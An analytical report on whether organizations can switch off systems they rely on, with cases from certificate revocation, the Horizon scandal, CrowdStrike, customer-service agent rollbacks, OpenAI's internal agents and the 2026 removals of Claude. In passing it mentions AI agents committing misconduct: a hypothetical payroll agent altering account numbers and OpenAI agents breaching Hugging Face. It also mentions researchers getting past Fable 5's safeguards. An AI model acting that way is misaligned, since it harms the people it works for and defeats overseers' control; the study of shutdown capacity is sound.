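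Court orders are harder to prevent, because an issuer cannot stop its customers from suing. The forum's slides suggest requiring issuers to contest such orders and publishing the names of customers who obtain them. In the discussion under Rowley's report, one participant warned that browser makers might instead shorten the deadline until no customer had time to reach a judge. That would protect the off switch but leave customers no time to prepare.

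Microsoft tested the new rules almost immediately. In April 2025 an outside researcher noticed that a Microsoft policy document wrongly described a technical setting in its certificates. The certificates were as Microsoft had intended, but the rules gave it five days to revoke any that did not match its published policy. About 75 million of the mismatched certificates were still valid. Microsoft PKI Services decided instead to revoke them in weekly batches from late May to mid-November. By late August it had revoked 7.6 million, while 36.9 million had expired before being revoked.

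Microsoft's reason for the delay was that software checks certificates against lists of revoked ones, and adding so many at once would have produced lists of more than 600 megabytes. Some programs could not have handled lists that large and might have rejected good certificates too. The off switch worked, but using it at full scale could have disrupted websites that had nothing to do with the mistake. Microsoft had known about this risk for years but had not finished splitting the lists into smaller ones. One participant in the discussion compared the revocation to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual, and, as with DigiCert, the delay itself did little harm. But Microsoft would have had the same problem if the certificates had been dangerous.

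In October 2025 the Chinese certificate issuer SHECA postponed a revocation by more than a week (wangjiatai, 2025, *SHECA*). The Greek issuer HARICA did better in July 2026, after an outsider reported that its certificates contained a setting its own policy no longer allowed. According to HARICA (2026), staff began preparing a mass revocation 23 minutes after the report arrived. They signaled customers' software to fetch new certificates, issued replacements for customers without such software, and checked which ones had failed. On 20 July, about two hours before the five-day deadline, they revoked 63,525 certificates in 17 minutes.

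HARICA met its deadline partly because it had five days, so its case does not show that an issuer could do the same work in 24 hours. It does support the view that organizations can remove their dependence through engineering, since HARICA spent nearly all its time preparing replacements. But DigiCert had also needed about five days, for slightly more certificates and without a plan like HARICA's.

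### Horizon and the Post Office

Britain's Post Office has taken much longer to remove its faulty system. Fujitsu supplies Horizon, the accounting software used in Post Office branches, under a contract signed in 1999. Many branches are run by self-employed sub-postmasters, who had to make up any missing money. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. Courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people on evidence from the system, many of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. The Independent reports that some went to prison or lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

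For years the Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in it could cause false shortfalls, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. The Post Office has kept using versions of Horizon, and its contract with Fujitsu now runs to 31 March 2027, more than seven years after the High Court judgment.

The Post Office still uses Fujitsu's Horizon system because its more than 11,000 branches need a system to take payments, pay out cash and keep accounts, and it has no other that can do the job. It planned to replace Horizon with its own software by March 2024, for £200 million. The estimate rose to as much as £2 billion and the Post Office abandoned the project, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. It then extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2026,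 and later by another year.

The Post Office's official notice, *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement*, relies on a rule that lets public bodies extend a contract without a new competition when changing supplier is impractical for economic or technical reasons. The Post Office's dependence on Horizon therefore became its legal ground for paying Fujitsu more. The Post Office says the latest year costs £41 million before tax. At that price, the £2 billion a replacement might have cost would pay for almost 49 years of extensions. The comparison is rough, since new software would have done more than Horizon does, but it suggests why renewing for another year kept looking cheaper.

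Keeping Horizon running in Post Office branches is easier to defend than treating its figures as proof of theft. The High Court judge found the version in use by 2019 far more robust than the earlier ones. Most of the worst harm came from relying on the figures as proof, which the Post Office could have stopped immediately without closing any branches. It stopped prosecuting people over Horizon shortfalls only around 2015, after 16 years. Similarly, an organization that cannot do without a faulty AI agent can stop treating its conclusions as proof, for example by having a person investigate before it punishes anyone the agent flags for wrongdoing.

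The Post Office decided how long to trust Horizon, but sub-postmasters were the ones harmed when the system was wrong. The Post Office had little financial reason to doubt it, since it gained money whenever a sub-postmaster paid to cover a false shortfall. The yearly extensions also resemble the payroll firm's decision each evening to wait one more day.

In 2026 the Post Office was still trying to separate Horizon from its supplier, Fujitsu. It planned to have another company run the software while it developed a replacement, and expected to award the contract for running Horizon by July, according to The London Economic.

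### Why CrowdStrike's customers stayed

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside a computer's operating system to spot attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

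Few customers left CrowdStrike after the crash. CrowdStrike's *CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call* covers August to October 2024, the first full quarter afterward. The company's gross retention rate, the share of existing subscription revenue it keeps, was about 97%, almost unchanged, and its annual recurring revenue was 27% higher than a year earlier. CrowdStrike reported that this revenue grew another 23% over the next year, to $4.92 billion. In the quarter to July 2026, the company reported record new business and rising retention rates.

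The early figures exaggerate customers' loyalty, because many customers had multi-year contracts and CrowdStrike offered them extra products after the crash. Many of those contracts must have come up for renewal by 2026, so the later figures are better evidence that customers chose to stay, but they do not show why. Some may have been satisfied, while others may have wanted to leave but found it too much trouble.

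Staying with CrowdStrike after the crash was reasonable for many customers. Suppose the crash cost a company $40 million and switching to a rival would cost $2 million. Switching would save money only if the chance of another such crash before the company's next supplier review were more than five percentage points higher with CrowdStrike than with the rival. CrowdStrike had found the cause, and it promised to release updates in stages and let customers delay them. Rival products often have similar access to the operating system and could fail in a similar way. Removing the software without a replacement would have left the company open to attack.

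The same calculation would be riskier for a suspect AI agent. CrowdStrike's fault was an accident that was obvious within minutes and that engineers could reproduce and correct. A company that has caught its payroll agent altering account numbers may not know why the agent did so or what else it changed, so the company has much less reason to trust a repair. CrowdStrike's customers also never had to decide whether to leave the faulty update running, because their computers had already crashed.

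### AI agents withdrawn from customer service

Organizations appear to switch off customer-service agents quite often. In a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, 74% said their organization had rolled back or shut down a live customer-facing AI agent because of a governance failure (Sinch, 2026). The most common causes were exposure of customers' data (31%), false statements or damage to the brand (22%), and the lack of an auditable record (16%), according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*.

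Sinch's finding that 74% of enterprises have rolled back AI agents, taken at face value, contradicts the claim that nobody turns an agent off once it is in use. But Sinch sells the messaging and voice services that carry these agents' conversations, and it gains if companies worry about how reliable their current systems are. For that reason, Carey (2026), in *New Sinch Data Reveals 74% of Enterprises Have Rolled Back AI Agents*, treats the results as vendor research.

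The 74% also combines companies that briefly returned to an earlier version of an agent with companies that abandoned their agent for good. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) puts the figure at 90% in France, while 38% of British respondents reported no rollbacks. Respondents may have differed over what counts as a rollback, which could help explain the difference between the two countries.

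The 74% figure doesn't show how critical the agents were or how long companies took to remove them. An agent that handles most of a bank's calls is harder to stop than one that answers questions about opening hours. The figure also counts every organization that stopped an agent at least once, so a company that withdrew one minor agent and kept three faulty ones would be included. Customer service is probably among the easier places to stop an agent, because many companies still have staff who can answer messages. About a third of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said the biggest effect of a failure was a longer support queue.

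The share that had withdrawn an agent was higher, at 81%, among organizations that described their guardrails (the controls on what an agent may do) as fully mature. Better monitoring may have found more faults, or these organizations may have run more agents and so had more chances to withdraw one. Companies prepared to stop an agent may also do so more readily, which would be consistent with a lower evidence threshold for firms that have a fallback. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

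### OpenAI's dependence on its own agents

AI companies use their agents to build the next ones, which gives them an unusual reason to keep the agents running. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If that measure is right, switching off all the agents would cut research output by at least two-thirds, and OpenAI would lose at least 20 days of output per researcher over two working weeks.

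Other departments now use agents heavily too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median use among the company's active internal users in customer support grew 32-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. This figure measures how much text the agents generate, not how much of the department's work would stop without them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. People must still be doing much of that coding and would be able to continue without the agents.

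Agents that do monitoring are harder to suspend. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing training depends on a person or system raising the alert. If agents do much of the monitoring, suspending them on suspicion could leave the company less able to notice the next problem. It would first need people or an unrelated system to take over the monitoring, or it would have to pause the training runs as well.

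OpenAI has disclosed serious misconduct by its agents, including the breach of Hugging Face. It also paused AI training for two weeks in 2026, Fortune reported, which is evidence that an AI company can accept a costly stop even while competing with rivals. But pausing training doesn't necessarily stop the agents already writing code or answering customers. Much less is known about whether OpenAI suspended any of those agents after an incident, for how long, or what it lost by doing so. If it published those details with each incident, outsiders could judge how well the company can operate without those agents.

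The same weekend OpenAI described how much its agents were speeding up its research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory. An appeal to the whole industry makes sense if competition is one reason companies keep their agents running.

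## Two removals of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice forced users to give up Anthropic's AI models. In February it gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, but the removal took more than seven. In June it restricted the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer the same day.

The February order followed a contract dispute, and the June order followed a report that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Neither followed misconduct by an AI agent, so the two cases show how hard it was to do without Claude, but not how people behave when they think an AI system is working against them.

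### Six months' notice for the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later built versions of it for national security work. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. During the talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

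On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days of the order to do so. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day, and the Treasury had removed it a week later. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The first two cases show that an organization can drop an AI model within a week if it has to, but they don't show what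 work it loses by doing so.

The Pentagon stood to lose more by removing Claude. Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on its classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift and summarize large amounts of intelligence faster than human analysts could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The military was also using it in the war with Iran.

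On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. She could grant exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). To get one, a unit had to show that it had no viable alternative and submit a plan for reducing the risk. This was sensible, since units could get more time only by explaining how they would use Claude more safely.

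### What stood in the way

Some Pentagon staff were slow to comply. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report that Air Force Times published in March, and many of them thought Claude was better than its rivals. One Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were using Claude to build workflows, or series of automated tasks. Each workflow they finished would have made Claude more work to remove.

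Other staff had already lost access. An official described people using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, which Claude had previously done for them. The official considered this wasteful, but Excel was a fallback of sorts that needed no new supplier or security approval.

The hardest system to change seemed to be Maven, which Palantir supplies to the military for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. According to one of Reuters' sources, Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the military contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

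A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that changing the model itself was simple. It took longer to disconnect Claude from each place where people used it and to get its replacement through security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there took months.

Kahn also worried about mistakes after the change. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. A new model would make different mistakes, and they might miss those while still looking for Claude's. If she is right, some of the problems caused by replacing Claude came after the new models were running, when the migration looked finished.

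However, Kahn described the Pentagon's version of Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. It worked on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. Some developers had built agents to search through data, according to Reuters' sources, but Claude mostly gave answers to people, who then took any action themselves. Without Claude, those people worked more slowly. If a firm switches off an agent that has standing permission to pay wages, nobody may be left doing that work, so the Pentagon's experience probably understates the disruption.

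### A moving deadline

The Pentagon finished more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline, but officials had moved the deadline twice by then. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes the changes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows six months, until 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies allows 180 days from her memo, until 2 September |
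| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocks the orders for the time being, but leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers |
| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, which moves the deadline to 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own instructions |
| 27 August | The California judge rules that the orders were unlawful |
| 10 September | An official says about 90% of the work has moved |
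| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the blacklisting |
| By 12 October | The Pentagon confirms that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

If the Pentagon finished on 12 October, it finished 46 days after the first deadline and 13 days after the last. The two memos had extended the deadline by a total of 33 days.

In June the Pentagon was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It then moved most of the work within about three months. The whole removal took seven and a half months at most, well under the 12 to 18 months Saunders had estimated for certification alone. He may have been too pessimistic, or officials may have hurried the reviews because the order came from the President, a priority an ordinary supplier could not count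 on.

### Conflicting accounts of the last months

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the 90% figure. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes him as telling reporters that "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work has been transitioned months ago". Michael expected to finish the rest by the end of September.

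The BBC's sources, however, said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, according to a Chinese-language summary by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. In the BBC's account, Claude was embedded in the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it organized satellite and drone images and helped identify possible targets. Maven does the same kind of work.

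Both accounts could be true. According to Michael, a tenth of the classified work had not moved by 10 September, and that tenth may have included systems used in the Iran campaign. Maven could also have been running on new models while some units kept using older Claude workflows alongside it. But if the BBC's sources meant Maven itself, either they or Michael was wrong.

Michael had an incentive to describe the move as nearly complete, because his department was defending the ban in court and the deadline was less than three weeks away. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and each may have known about only a few systems. Michael and the sources agree that some classified work still ran on Claude in September, so the dispute over Maven makes little difference to when the Pentagon finished. It matters more for judging how hard Maven was to change. If Palantir had moved it off Claude by early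 summer, the system that people expected to be hardest took about four months.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the military now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as some open-weight ones, and that people building applications could choose among them. Palantir sells the software that lets them choose, and Sankar credited it with driving the company's commercial growth. "No operational impact" may also mean only that missions went ahead, which could be true even if the staff who had gone back to Excel were working much longer hours.

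Michael went further and told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had improved since then, so both judgments may have been fair when they were made.

Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, an unclassified service that didn't let users build agents or connect AI to their email. Anthropic and the Pentagon had only been discussing adding Claude to that service when they fell out. The time difference is therefore weak evidence of the effect of removing Claude from classified systems.

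### Why it took so long

The technical work best explains why the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude when the Treasury needed a week. Pentagon staff had to find replacements, get them approved for classified networks and rebuild workflows. A former defense official told the BBC that these tools were not "plug and play" and that removing them after integration would be painful. Removal was also difficult for contractors because one company's software often contains another's. Breaking Defense points out that users may not know which of their applications rely on Claude.

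Much of the delay had nothing to do with technology, though. The Air Force took seven weeks after Davies's second memo to issue its own instructions, which were less than a page long. Its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July asking them to remove Claude by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the date from this notice had less than eight weeks.

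The lawsuits probably account for the longest postponement. Davies issued her second memo a week after the California judge blocked the orders, mainly to stop calling Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. She seems to have wanted a basis for the removal that the judge would allow. Counting 180 days from the new memo extended the deadline by 27 days.

People also had good reason to expect a reversal. On 4 March, after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The technology chief of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out in the hope of a settlement, and some contractors were considering ways to remove Claude that would let them restore it quickly. If the Pentagon had settled in May, those who delayed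 would have avoided migrating away from Claude and back.

This hope cannot explain most of the time the move took, because the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work before the appeals court ruled in its favor, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported on 25 September. Users' preference for Claude is also a weak explanation for the later months, because the evidence for it comes from March, when the order was new and the replacements were not ready. That preference may well have slowed the start.

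The last tenth of the work is the hardest to explain. The systems involved may have been the most tightly connected to Claude, or their users may have been the most attached to it. The final deadline fell four days after the appeals court's decision, so the fact that Claude's use ended soon afterward is consistent with either explanation.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had stronger safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos was for a small group of organizations that used it to find and fix security flaws.

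At 1 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, government officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models within 90 minutes or face licensing restrictions, according to an Axios report summarized in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Commerce also threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges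 Over AI Models*.

Anthropic cut off Americans even though the order did not require it to, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An operator can make a graduated response only if it has already built narrower controls.

Anthropic had four hours and 21 minutes between the officials' call and the formal order, if Axios's source was right about the call. Its customers had almost no notice, and the company apologized to them. Its other models stayed available.

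Security specialists made the clearest complaints. More than a hundred technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said companies had been using Mythos to look for flaws and test their defenses, and the ban would cut these experiments short.

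These losses are real, but customers mostly lost things they had hoped to do. In three days, few firms could have dismissed the staff who did a job before Fable or let their written procedures go out of date. A customer whose new agent ran on Fable could usually go back to whatever it had used on Monday. The executives wanted the ban lifted, so their letter is not a neutral estimate of the damage. Nobody seems to have measured the losses from the suspension.

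Customers could also switch to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was still running, or to rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same flaws, so customers could probably have used an older model for this kind of security work. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it made the order look unnecessary. If Anthropic was right that no other model was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws, customers who wanted Mythos for harder security work had no equal substitute.

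On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Customers who reached Fable through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait longer. Anthropic had added a filter to the restored version that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. A firm that had built a coding agent on Fable would have been wise to retest it before relying on it.

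### The two cases compared

| | The Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Use before the order | More than a year | Three days |
| Substitutes at the time | None publicly known on classified networks | Older Claude models and rivals |
| Who could stop it | The Pentagon and its contractors, one system at a time | Anthropic, for everyone at once |
| Time from order to end of use | Over seven months | Hours |
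| Who bore the disruption | Mainly the Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic and its customers |
| Outcome | Replacement by other models | Restoration after 19 days |

The Pentagon had justified its ban partly by the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Evidence before the US District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once it was running on the military's systems. That lack of access protected the Pentagon from a sudden cutoff like the one Fable's customers suffered. It also meant that nobody could stop every copy at once, so a shutdown order to the developer, of the kind the AI Kill Switch Act would allow, might not have affected the military's copies.

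The administration gave the Pentagon six months to give up a model its operations relied on, but gave Anthropic's customers no time. This could be because officials pay more attention to outages they will have to deal with themselves, or because a model used for three days is much easier to give up than one used for more than a year. The civilian agencies had to deal with their own outages and still got no grace period, which suggests that the depth of the Pentagon's dependence mattered more than whose outage it was.

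The Pentagon called Claude an unacceptable risk and then kept using it for seven months, during a war. This is strong evidence that dependence makes an off switch nominal only if officials believed Claude was dangerous. If they did not, their slowness does not show how long they would keep using a model they considered dangerous. The California judge doubted that officials believed in the risk. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The judge concluded that the real purpose was to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government. The Washington appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. In an earlier ruling, it had declined to interfere in how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk.

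The case counts against the claim that an organization will never give up an AI model it relies on. The Pentagon removed one that many of its staff preferred, during a war and with no approved substitute at the start. It moved the work to other models, so it remained as dependent on AI as before. Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several models already approved for classified work, the Pentagon should be able to replace the next one much faster, unless the reason for removing it applies to them all.

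Neither case combined heavy dependence with a sudden stop, which is what the payroll manager faces on Thursday afternoon. The Pentagon had months to prepare, and Fable's customers had barely started to rely on it. The staff who went back to Excel in March came closest, but they kept working, though more slowly, because they still knew how to search the data themselves.
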